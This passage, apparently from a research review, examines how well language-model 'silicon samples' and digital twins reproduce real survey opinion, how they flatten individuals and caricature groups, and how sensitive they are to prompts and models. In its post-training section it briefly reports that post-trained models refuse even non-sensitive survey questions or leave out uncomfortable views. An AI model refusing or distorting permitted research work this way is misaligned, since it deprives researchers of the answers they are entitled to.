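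Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in their five experiments. When the model had interview and survey data, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92, but the median simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. It was 8.2 times too large when the model had only demographic facts. In one experiment, the treatment had practically no effect on real people, but the demographic simulation produced a statistically significant one.

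Predictions get worse as questions become more complicated. Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, and found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another factor, such as a message that persuades younger people but annoys older ones. Field experiments, which take place in ordinary life, are also hard to predict. *Simulating Public Opinion* summarizes research in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and studies outside the West.

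These results are encouraging for simulating the effect of a briefing paper, but reading one message alone is very different from arguing with strangers for two days.

### Familiar questions, new questions and the midterms

Verasight's 16 questions show how much depends on whether a question is familiar. The simulation missed by 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress and by 2.1 on approval of Donald Trump. Both errors are close to what a second real poll of 1,000 people would produce. The average over all the questions was 6.6 points, and the worst results were on these:

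- how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026 (12.8 points)
- what to do about taxes, spending and the deficit (11.0)
- whether they would consider a candidate from a new party (10.1)
- whether to deport all undocumented immigrants (9.2)
- whether Washington, DC should become a state (8.8)

According to Morris and colleagues, party, ideology and past vote, which were all in the profile, account for over 95% of the variation in answers to the two easy questions. The models could also learn from the thousands of results pollsters have published on presidential approval. The harder questions included those on the Venezuela strike, which happened after GPT-5.4 had finished training, and the federal budget, on which few people have a settled view. These reasons don't easily explain why deportation was also hard, since it is a well-known issue.

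The researchers added current news to the prompt to improve the answers, but this mostly made them worse, because the model used the news summary as a guide to how everybody should answer. An earlier Verasight study of 52 questions, mostly on non-political subjects such as health and technology, found an average error of 14.5 points. Verasight sells human surveys, so it has little reason to hide such results, but it also reported the successes.

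When a simulation is tested on a past survey, the model may have been trained on the published results. Verasight avoided this problem by predicting the US midterm elections of November 2026. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, and fixed its predictions five weeks before election day. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares these predictions, and polling averages from the same date, with preliminary election results.

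| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Typical error here means root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight than small ones. The real polls did better, but neither method did well, and the polls picked only one more winner in 14 races. The simulation also depended on real data, since the researchers had adjusted its profiles to match the 2024 results and recent surveys of party identification. Verasight has an obvious interest in the comparison, but these figures don't make polling look very good.

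An academic test on the House of Representatives elections erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. These additions moved the estimate towards the Democrats compared with a version that used only demographics. Polls suggested that this was the right direction, but the simulation overshot, putting the Democrats 18.7 points ahead when the polling average had them 8.7 ahead.

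One simulation leaned too far towards Republicans compared with the election results, and another leaned too far towards Democrats compared with the polls. They used different methods and covered different races, but their opposite errors make it unlikely that there is a fixed bias a user could subtract.

### Unusual people and less familiar countries

In the Senate test, the simulation erred most on young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 also had trouble with independents. The prompts for such people contain no strong party loyalty from which the model could infer their other views. This makes the man from South Carolina in Verasight's example, a very liberal independent and non-voter, a difficult case.

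Simulations can also be less accurate for people from less well-documented groups. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work in Singapore that found simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Bickley notes that some differences in accuracy in the American experiments favoured white and Republican samples. Better information about each person can narrow such gaps. Park and colleagues found that when simulations used only demographic facts, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the ideological groups that were easiest and hardest to predict. Using interviews and survey answers together cut this to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered when asked twice.

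In their own study, Lam and colleagues asked a few questions at a time and found that the simulated averages were off by 0.31 standard deviations on moral questions and by 0.60 on the effects of immigration. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, so using it as the unit of error allows questions with different scales to be compared. Moral views change slowly and much has been written about them, while views on immigration depend more on local circumstances, such as who does which jobs in Singapore.

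But the simulated respondents' moral answers were also suspiciously strict. On a scale where 1 means "never justifiable", real Singaporeans gave an average of 2.51 to claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. The simulated ones averaged 1.00, so practically all of them rated it never justifiable. They were just as strict about theft and bribery. This may come from the well-mannered Assistant that developers create in post-training, but Lam and colleagues did not test a base model, so it's hard to be sure.

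The simulations did poorly at matching individual Singaporeans. About 40% of a simulated respondent's answers matched the real person's. The immigration questions had three options, so random answers would have matched a third of the time.

Comparisons between countries show that some models use little of the profile they are given. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) simulated the answers of European Social Survey participants from 30 countries to 42 questions. When the prompt contained only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones (median correlation -0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding education, income, politics and the rest of the profile brought no consistent improvement.

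The models seem to have applied a general picture of opinion in a country, such as Portugal or Finland, to everyone from there. Their match with individual respondents was negligible. They even ranked some countries backwards when the prompt gave a numerical answer scale without explaining what each end meant. A much simpler method, averaging the real results of neighbouring countries, estimated a country's opinions more accurately than any of the simulations. Wang used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may be weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

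Imam tested stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, on an easier task. He gave them a country's overall result on a question and asked them to estimate how a group within it, such as women or people over 65, had answered. On one set of recent European survey results, the total variation distance between the models' estimates and the groups' actual answers was 3.7 to 3.9 points. Using the national result for every group gave 5.1 points, and assuming that each group differed from the national result by as much as it had in the previous survey gave 4.1. The models were therefore more accurate than both simple methods, but only slightly more accurate than the one based on the previous survey. Imam founded a company that sells a competing model, so he had no obvious incentive to favor Claude.

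### When to expect a good match

A silicon sample is most likely to match real people under these conditions:

- The user needs an overall percentage, or wants to know which of several messages works best. Individual answers and the size of an effect are much less reliable.
- Pollsters have asked the question often, and opinion has not shifted since the model's training.
- The answer follows from something in the profile. Party is enough for presidential approval, but other subjects need an interview or earlier answers on related topics.
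- The people concerned belong to groups and countries about which a lot has been written.

A simulation that matches people on one question may not match them on the next. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) uses the term "validate-then-simulate" for checking a simulation on one question and then trusting it on others. It gives the example of researchers who reproduce the main results of trust games with language models, then argue that the models can be used to study human trust in general.

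In Verasight's first and simplest study, researchers gave the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The simulated approval rating for Trump was about four points off, which would have been good enough for many purposes. On the less familiar question of whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, the simulated respondents put the wrong side ahead, and almost none of them answered "don't know". The more elaborate method in Verasight's 2026 study reduced the errors on familiar political questions, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions remained. Having the model reason step by step about each profile helped most, while switching to a newer model did not reliably help.

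Most questions a mini-public would take up are more like questions about zoning than about presidential approval. For example, before the organizers of the 2023 deliberative polls asked people whether chatbots should use old conversations, few had a settled opinion, and there were few earlier polls for a model to learn from.

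## Where do simulations flatten people and caricature groups?

A sample of AI-simulated respondents can match a country's overall opinion and still misrepresent the people who hold it. It flattens a group when the simulated members differ from each other less than real members do, and it caricatures groups when they differ from each other more, or more stereotypically, than real groups do. A user who sees only the national percentage will notice neither error. In a simulated mini-public, these errors would make members agree too readily with people like themselves and disagree too often with everyone else.

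### How a correct total can hide the errors

Suppose a population has two equal-sized groups. In a real survey, 60% of group A and 40% of group B support a policy. In the simulation, support is 95% in group A and 5% in group B. Overall support is 50% in both the survey and the simulation.

Variance, a standard measure of how much answers differ, makes the error visible. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a group in which a share p says yes has a variance of p × (1 − p). This is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the group splits evenly. The variance of the whole population has two parts:

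total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

In the real survey, each group has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. For the simulation, the same calculations give a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 within each group and 0.45² = 0.2025 between groups.

| | Real | Simulated |
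|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 60% | 95% |
| Support in group B | 40% | 5% |
| Overall support | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.2025 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total variance stays the same, but group membership accounts for 4% of it in the real population and 81% in the simulated one. Two randomly chosen members of group A would disagree 48% of the time in the real population and 9.5% of the time in the simulated one.

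If a simulation matches the overall share of yes answers to a yes/no question, any variance it loses within groups has to reappear between them, so it flattens people and caricatures groups at the same time. Questions with a longer scale allow other combinations. For example, if two groups really average 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale and every simulated member gives their group's average, the gap between the groups is right but the variation within them is gone. A simulation that gets the overall share of yes answers wrong can lose variation both within and between groups, as when 98% of group A and 96% of group B say yes.

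### How large the gaps become

The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit American polling organization, published a test of digital twins in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith reports that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In another chapter of the research, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and answered some questions almost unanimously. Results also varied by AI model. Pew isn't a neutral judge, because it believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, but it has less to lose than a company that sells surveys.

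The same simulated survey can exaggerate gaps between groups on some questions and produce near-unanimous answers on others. For example, it might split Democrats and Republicans too sharply over a party issue, then have nearly everyone give the same respectable answer to a question about honesty. The second problem appears in the study by Lam and colleagues, where practically all the simulated Singaporeans rated benefit fraud as never justifiable.

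Exaggerated gaps between groups can mislead anyone who acts on them. If two groups differ by 5 points in reality and by 50 in a simulation, a company might design a separate product for each group even though their answers are nearly the same.

A simulation can badly misestimate a small group's opinion and still get the overall figure nearly right. If a group makes up 12% of a sample and the simulation misses its opinion by 20 points, the overall figure moves by only 2.4 points, and an opposite error elsewhere can cancel even that. Verasight's first simulation came within four points of the overall percentages on familiar political questions, according to the company's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, but its errors for groups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of this is noise in the human survey, since a real sample of 50 people can easily be off by 14 points. But chance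 doesn't push the gaps between groups consistently in one direction, so it can't explain the exaggeration that Pew found.

The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering subjects from health and crime to technology and values. Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Assigning every group the survey's average would have produced smaller errors than using the models' answers for each group.

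That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because someone had to run the survey to learn its average. Claude did better than the national figure alone in Imam's test, but the prompt supplied that figure. Most people who buy a silicon sample hope to avoid the survey, so Ratto's test is closer to how they would use it.

The distortions also appear in subjects that have little to do with politics. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three models to generate 554,940 sets of answers, 60 for each of the 9,249 participants in a 2012 American arts survey. The prompt gave details such as age, race, sex, education and income, then asked whether the person liked to listen to each of 17 kinds of music, from opera to bluegrass to hip-hop. The simulated people liked too many kinds. The models also caricatured how taste varies with gender and race, reproduced links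 between taste and social class that no longer hold, and misjudged which tastes go together. A music company might get a passable estimate of one genre's popularity from such data, but it couldn't rely on the data to learn who its customers are.

### Digital twins are too much alike

A natural remedy is to tell the model more about each person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 19 studies, with outcomes registered in advance to prevent selective reporting. Each digital twin's prompt included about 128,000 characters of questionnaire data from the Twin-2K-500 data set, covering personality, reasoning, economic choices and demographics. The researchers invited the same people back for new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy, luxury goods and hiring, and compared their responses with those of their twins. In total, 1,784 people took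 part, and the studies compared 164 outcomes.

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth of the range, so accuracy is 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do so too. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two sets of answers, and 0 would mean none.

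| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation with real people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but random answers score 0.629. Most of the improvement over random guessing came from the model's general idea of how anyone would answer. The demographic facts added about one percentage point, and the hundreds of other answers added almost nothing to accuracy. Those answers did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still weak.

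The correlation can rise without the answers getting closer. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar age and background, one of whom rates a feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but only the full twins show who feels it more. Roughly the same thing happened in the real data on that question, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy barely changed.

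Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for their interview-based simulations, but they calculated it across the different questions that one person answered. A high correlation is easier to get this way, because a model can do well by predicting that most people approve of kindness and disapprove of theft, without any information about the individual. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across different people's answers to the same question, which is the comparison a researcher needs to learn who would support a policy.

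They group the twins' errors into five distortions. One is that the twins are not individual enough. Their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A full twin's answers were also closer to what the model answered with no information about anyone than to the person's own answers, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simulations also stereotype people. The full twins were even closer to the twins built from 14 demographic facts, with an average distance of 0.132. So although the prompt contained a great deal of personal information, the model's answers mostly followed a short demographic description.

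Accuracy differed between groups, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. The digital twins more closely matched people who were better educated, richer, politically moderate or moderate in how often they attended religious services. This is a problem for a procedure meant to include everybody, because these people are already the most likely to attend a public meeting.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than the people they simulated to believe that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were also more comfortable with technology. They were more accepting of algorithms that choose whom to hire, and saw targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A developer who used such twins to decide whether chatbots should use people's old conversations could therefore get a more favourable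 answer than the public would give.

Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to make no mistakes. Real shoppers tend to favour an option more when a clearly worse version of it is added to the list, and to favour the middle option over the extremes, but the twins did not. Like people, the twins preferred whatever option was preselected in a classic experiment, but they did not in a new version of it. This is probably because the classic result was in the model's training data, so replicating a famous experiment is poor evidence that a twin behaves like a person.

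Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a model trained specifically to predict behaviour, and they varied the amount of randomness. The best correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness set to zero. All these models are now at least a generation old, but within this set, choosing a newer one didn't solve the problem. The twins did relatively well on personality and on people's dealings with technology, and worse on politics and on questions where one answer makes a person look good.

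### Real people without a counterpart

A simulation can match the percentage of real people who give each answer to every question, yet combine the answers in ways that no real person does. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should raise taxes and whether it should expand public services. Half of the real participants say yes to both, and half say no to both. In the simulation, half say yes only to raising taxes, and half say yes only to expanding services. Support for each proposal is 50% in both samples, but no simulated person has the same pair of views as any real participant.

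Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a score that catches this, the respondent coverage gap. It treats each person's complete set of answers as a point and looks for the nearest simulated person. The distance between two people is the average difference in their answers over all the questions. For yes/no questions, that is simply the share on which they disagree. The formula is:

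respondent coverage gap = D(real to simulated) ÷ D(real to real)

The numerator is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest simulated person. The denominator is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. Using the 95th percentile instead of the average focuses the measure on people who are hard to match, while leaving out the most extreme few.

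If a survey has ten yes/no questions, a real person at the 95th percentile might disagree with the nearest other real person on three questions and with the nearest simulated person on four. The gap is then 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33. A gap of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as a second sample of real people would, so a gap above 1 means some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

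The researchers tested six models on 100 questions from each of two American surveys, the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. Each comparison used 100 real and 100 simulated people who shared the same attributes, such as women in their thirties. The researchers then ran three simple statistical methods without a language model. "Independent answers" draws each answer separately from the real percentages, so it can easily produce an atheist who prays every day. "Two types" sorts people into two types, each with its own percentages. "Linked pairs", which the researchers call a Gaussian copula, also preserves how strongly each pair of answers goes together.

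| Source of the respondents | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, election survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Linked pairs | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Two types | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent answers | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that ignores whether a person's views fit together. The statistical methods had an important advantage because the researchers fitted them to the answers of the same people they were trying to cover. They show what is possible with real data and can't replace a survey. To see how much of the problem lay in the individual percentages, the researchers adjusted the models' answers until the percentages for each question matched the real ones. The gap narrowed to between 1.126 and 1.232, which was better than drawing answers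 separately but not better than either of the other two methods. The remaining gap came from how the answers combined within a person.

Simulating more people narrows the gap very slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at this scale still had gaps of about 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, it would take 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people to cover 100 real people as well as another 100 real people do. Larger models mostly helped, as did giving the model all of a simulated person's earlier answers, but no setting beat the linked-pairs method. The tests covered only American surveys and ordinary persona prompts, so training a model on survey answers might do better.

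Models can fail this test in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko distinguish them by reversing the question and measuring how far each simulated person is from the nearest real one. Three models, including Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, produced people who were close to a real person but clustered around typical sets of answers. The other three, including the small GPT-5.4-nano, produced some people on the election survey who were unusually far from any real person. The clustering is a form of flattening, and it would remove unusual participants from a simulated mini-public without adding obviously strange ones that might alert researchers to the problem.

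Kumagae and Kaneko connect these patterns with earlier work by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, who warned in 2025 that models both flatten identity groups and misportray them. A model misportrays a group when it answers as outsiders imagine the group's members, rather than as the members themselves would. Wang and her colleagues compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. Their concern is not only statistical, because some groups have a long history of other people speaking for them. A simulated blind person who expresses what sighted people think about blindness adds to that history, even if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly.

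### Some simulations pull groups together

Models sometimes understate the differences between groups instead of exaggerating them. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which tested how much of a person's record a model needs, found that models made American groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. A reversed difference is especially misleading for anyone who wants to know which group objects to a proposal.

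In the simulation that Morris and colleagues ran for Verasight, GPT-5.4 also moved every party group towards an even split. The errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but 6.6 for the population as a whole, because they partly cancelled. If 90% of one party and 10% of the other support a policy, and a simulation gives 75% and 25%, the total is still 50%. But variance within the parties rises from 0.09 to 0.1875 and variance between them falls from 0.16 to 0.0625, so the simulated parties would look much more willing to compromise than the real ones.

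Part of the disagreement might come from how researchers record answers. Recording only the most likely answer exaggerates the difference between two groups when support is above 50% in one and below 50% in the other. Morris and colleagues averaged probabilities instead. An underconfident model might assign a 75% chance of support to a loyal partisan whose real chance is 90%, and averaging such numbers would make the parties look closer together than they are.

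This can't be the whole explanation, because Ratto found both errors in the same study. The models compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups depending on the topic, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. On specific questions, they erased differences in daily experience, such as access to services, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race. The erased differences seem to conflict with the finding in *Necessary for What?* that simulations preserve differences in circumstances. So a user who knows that a simulation gets group differences wrong still doesn't know whether to make them larger or smaller.

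### Where the errors may come from

One suspected cause is the text that models learn from. People write about groups mostly when they seem different, and rarely about what, for example, men and women agree on. Outsiders also write much of the text about a group, and online text seldom states who its author is. That makes it hard for a model to learn how members of the group talk when they are not talking about their identity. The outdated links between music and social class in the study by Ma and colleagues fit this explanation, since fiction writers still use a taste for opera to signal wealth, although it is no longer a reliable sign of it.

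The persona prompt can make this worse. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change one demographic detail and keep the rest of the simulated person the same. The models' answers changed with every detail, even where real people's answers showed no such effect. Being a woman usually has little bearing on how someone answers a survey about parking, but a model told "you are a woman" may respond as if that were a clue to what the researcher wants. The same paper found that simulated answers covered too narrow a range and fitted together too well. Real people often hold views that don't match. A conservative may support a liberal policy because of something that happened to a relative, for example, and a stereotype leaves such people out.

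A second possible cause is that models give the typical answer for a described person instead of drawing from the range of answers such people give. If most rural pensioners support a policy, "support" is a sensible guess about any one of them, but a model that gives that answer for every simulated pensioner leaves out the opponents.

Adding randomness evidently does little to recover the missing people. Software for running a language model has a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely words more or less likely to appear. Kumagae and Kaneko varied it from 0.1 to 1.5, and the coverage gap changed by no more than 0.033 for any model. Higher temperatures did move the simulated people further from anyone real, evidently by adding noise to the stereotypes. When the models reasoned for longer before answering, they clustered more around typical answers, which suggests that thinking more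 carefully about what such a person would say can strengthen this tendency.

Post-training is the third possible cause. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) point out that developers want to remove the prejudice and misinformation a base model picks up from the internet, whereas someone simulating a population needs a model that can reproduce them. They quote one guideline for making models less harmful, under which a model should respond cautiously even to accurate statistics about racial differences in unemployment. This policy is defensible for a chatbot, but most survey respondents don't answer that way.

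A base model's probabilities match the text it learned from fairly well. Post-training is known to weaken this match dramatically, though less so in larger models, and to reduce the variety of answers to the same prompt. It also makes a model better at following instructions and taking on a described role. But it can cause refusals, even on questions that aren't sensitive, and details such as which sports team a person supports can affect whether a model answers.

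Less varied answers and greater responsiveness to roles could together produce the pattern in the two-group example. If a model follows "you are a Republican" more faithfully and varies its answers less when playing any one Republican, variance between parties will rise and variance within them will fall. This is an inference from the separate effects, and it doesn't always happen, as in the simulations that pull parties together.

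Lyman and colleagues compared answers from post-trained and base versions of six openly available models with each other and with human answers. Post-training affected how well the models followed instructions, whether they completed the task and what their answers contained, but neither version was better overall. A base model may preserve a wider range of opinion but drift from its assigned persona, while a post-trained model stays in the role but may lecture, refuse or leave out uncomfortable views. Using base models is therefore not a simple fix for flattening, and the researchers recommend testing several models on the task at hand before choosing one.

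These causes could also reinforce each other. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if people publish simulated answers as human ones, developers may train the next models on them. Those models would learn the narrow range and the invented group differences as facts about people. Researchers might then find it harder to detect the errors, because some of the "human" data they compare against would also have come from a language model.

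## How much do the results change with the prompt and the model?

A simulation's answers also depend on details that add no information about the people being simulated, such as whether the prompt lists a person's age before their party. This makes flattening and caricature harder to correct, because the simulation doesn't always err in the same way. Researchers have to settle many such details, often with no good reason to prefer one choice over another.

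### The order of the facts

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, the demographics and ideology of 200 participants in a large American election survey. They asked it for each person's view on 30 policies, and did this 100 times, shuffling the order of the facts but keeping the wording the same.

Simulated support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, and a few of the orders produced a majority for it. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The highest and lowest estimates were at least 10 points apart on 13 of the 30 policies.

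These are the extremes of 100 runs, and a typical run was about two points from the average. The researchers didn't show how much the estimates vary when the order stays the same. Suchecki and Florès measured this randomness in GPT-5-mini by asking identical questions three times, and it made up 17.5% of the variation in the answers. If GPT-3.5 Turbo was equally random, 100 runs with 200 people would spread over about seven points even without reordering. So the smallest range, six points on border patrols, could be entirely random, but ranges of 16 or 20 points probably aren't.

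### The question and its answer options

A survey that asks "How important is religion in your life?" can list the answers from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way round, as in an example from *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested both directions with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Reversing the scale moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length, equivalent to a shift from 2.0 to 2.6 on a four-option scale. The paper suggests that the model's small size may partly explain the shift.

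In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found that larger models gave more consistent answers when the prompt changed. But every model they tested favoured the last option on the list and remained sensitive to paraphrasing.

Some models tend to choose the first option instead. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that the order of the options influenced the answers of 43 models in a 2024 test using questions from the American Community Survey. Shor and colleagues, who discuss the same research, add that the models tended to choose whichever option was labeled "A". Once the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to random, which suggests that the original answers largely reflected the labeling rather than any information about the American population.

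Results also depend on how researchers collect the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reviews evidence that the option with the highest probability of being a model's first word often differs from the answer the model writes when it can respond freely. Telling the model to take a clear stance can also change the answer.

### Which facts the prompt contains

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adding facts to a persona prompt helps only when those facts correlate with answers to the question in real survey data. Even a relevant fact can distort the simulated answers if the model gives it too much weight. Suchecki and Florès call this problem over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than the same facts determine a real person's answer.

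The prompts contained 31 facts about each real European: country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature. These facts accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers. They accounted for more variation in the models' answers, equal to 62% of the real people's total variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

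The models' answers depended heavily on persona facts that resemble the question. Among real people, the best predictor of feeling personally responsible for reducing climate change was the country they lived in. For GPT-5-mini, it was how much the person cared about nature, which accounted for 62% of the persona's explanatory power, compared with 25% among real people. If a researcher includes how much a person cares about nature in the prompt, the model's answer will be close to a restatement of it.

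Suchecki and Florès then withheld from GPT-5-mini the three most influential facts for each question. This changed 53% of the answers, whereas asking again with the same prompt changed about 30%. Deleting the facts and marking them "not recorded" had similar effects, so the shorter prompt was not the main cause.

When the model had less information, its answers became more alike, and the share choosing the most popular option rose from 45% to 55%. The model relied on a few of the remaining facts, and nothing in its answers showed that anything was missing. The order of the facts may also have affected the answers, since the researchers always put the personal values last, just before the question, and did not test other orders.

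### How much randomness to allow

Temperature, the randomness setting, has no obviously correct value either. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) found that low temperatures made simulated answers cluster on a few options. Their spread was closest to that of real people's answers at temperatures between 1.12 and 1.20. The researchers tested nothing above 1.2, so the best value may be higher.

A temperature that gets the spread right can still get other things wrong. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. One measured their belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Among the real people, the two scores correlated at 0.26. The table shows the correlation between GPT-3.5's simulated scores when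 only the temperature changed.

| Temperature | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | -0.18 |
| Real people | 0.26 |

The results do not rise or fall steadily with temperature, so someone who had tried only 0.5 and 1.5 would have had no reason to expect a nearly perfect result between them. Users cannot adjust GPT-5-mini's temperature, but they can choose how long it reasons before answering.

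### Changing the model

Switching models can reverse a conclusion. In Suchecki and Florès's study, Gemini's simulated respondents trusted other people less than the real Europeans did, and GPT-5-mini's trusted other people more, each by about half a standard deviation. Gemini's respondents also rated immigrants' contribution to the country lower than the real Europeans did, while GPT-5-mini's rated it much higher.

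A milder version of the problem appears in experiments. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) repeated a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people judge information to be, using several models in place of human respondents. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects and the factors that strengthened or weakened them varied from model to model.

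Newer models have not clearly solved this. In the comparison by Shor and colleagues, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the majority side on 27 of the 30 policies, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 24. But GPT-5-mini's estimates of support had a larger average error, 14.0 points against 10.2. Gemini 3 Flash was also slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash, with average errors of 9.0 and 8.2 points. Cummins found no general advantage for newer models. These are mostly small or older models, so the best models of late 2026 may be steadier, but users would have to test that before relying on it.

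### Updates to the same model

A model can also change while keeping its name. The best-known example is a 2024 paper by Bisbee and colleagues, which Shor and colleagues discuss as an early warning. In 2023, Bisbee's team had ChatGPT rate groups such as Republicans, immigrants and Christians from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), answering as each of 7,530 real survey participants. The overall averages were close to the participants' own.

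The team then used regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic, such as age or income, goes with the ratings when the other characteristics are held constant. In the simulated data, 48% of these estimates, called coefficients, differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of the ones that differed had the opposite sign. An opposite sign could lead a researcher to conclude that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel colder.

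They also ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. The April and June answers differed by no more than chance would explain. By July, OpenAI had updated the model, and the ratings had moved noticeably towards the middle, with the coldest ones rising most. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to work out why.

Researchers can now often choose a dated version of a model that the developer promises not to change, which prevents unnoticed updates for as long as the developer keeps that version available. In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep the old ChatGPT model for less than three months after updating it. Suchecki and Florès used a dated version of GPT-5-mini. When they repeated their questions about a week later, 69.9% of the answers were identical, compared with 70.5% for immediate repeats.

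### People are inconsistent too

People's survey answers also depend on how the question is worded, so pollsters sometimes give two wordings to random halves of a sample. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) bases its test of simulations on this practice. A good simulation should reproduce people's inconsistencies, so it would count in a simulated sample's favour if it reacted to a change of wording as people do.

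People's scores on personality tests hardly depend on the order of the questions. *CAPE* (2025) reports that the same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but that the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed substantially with the order.

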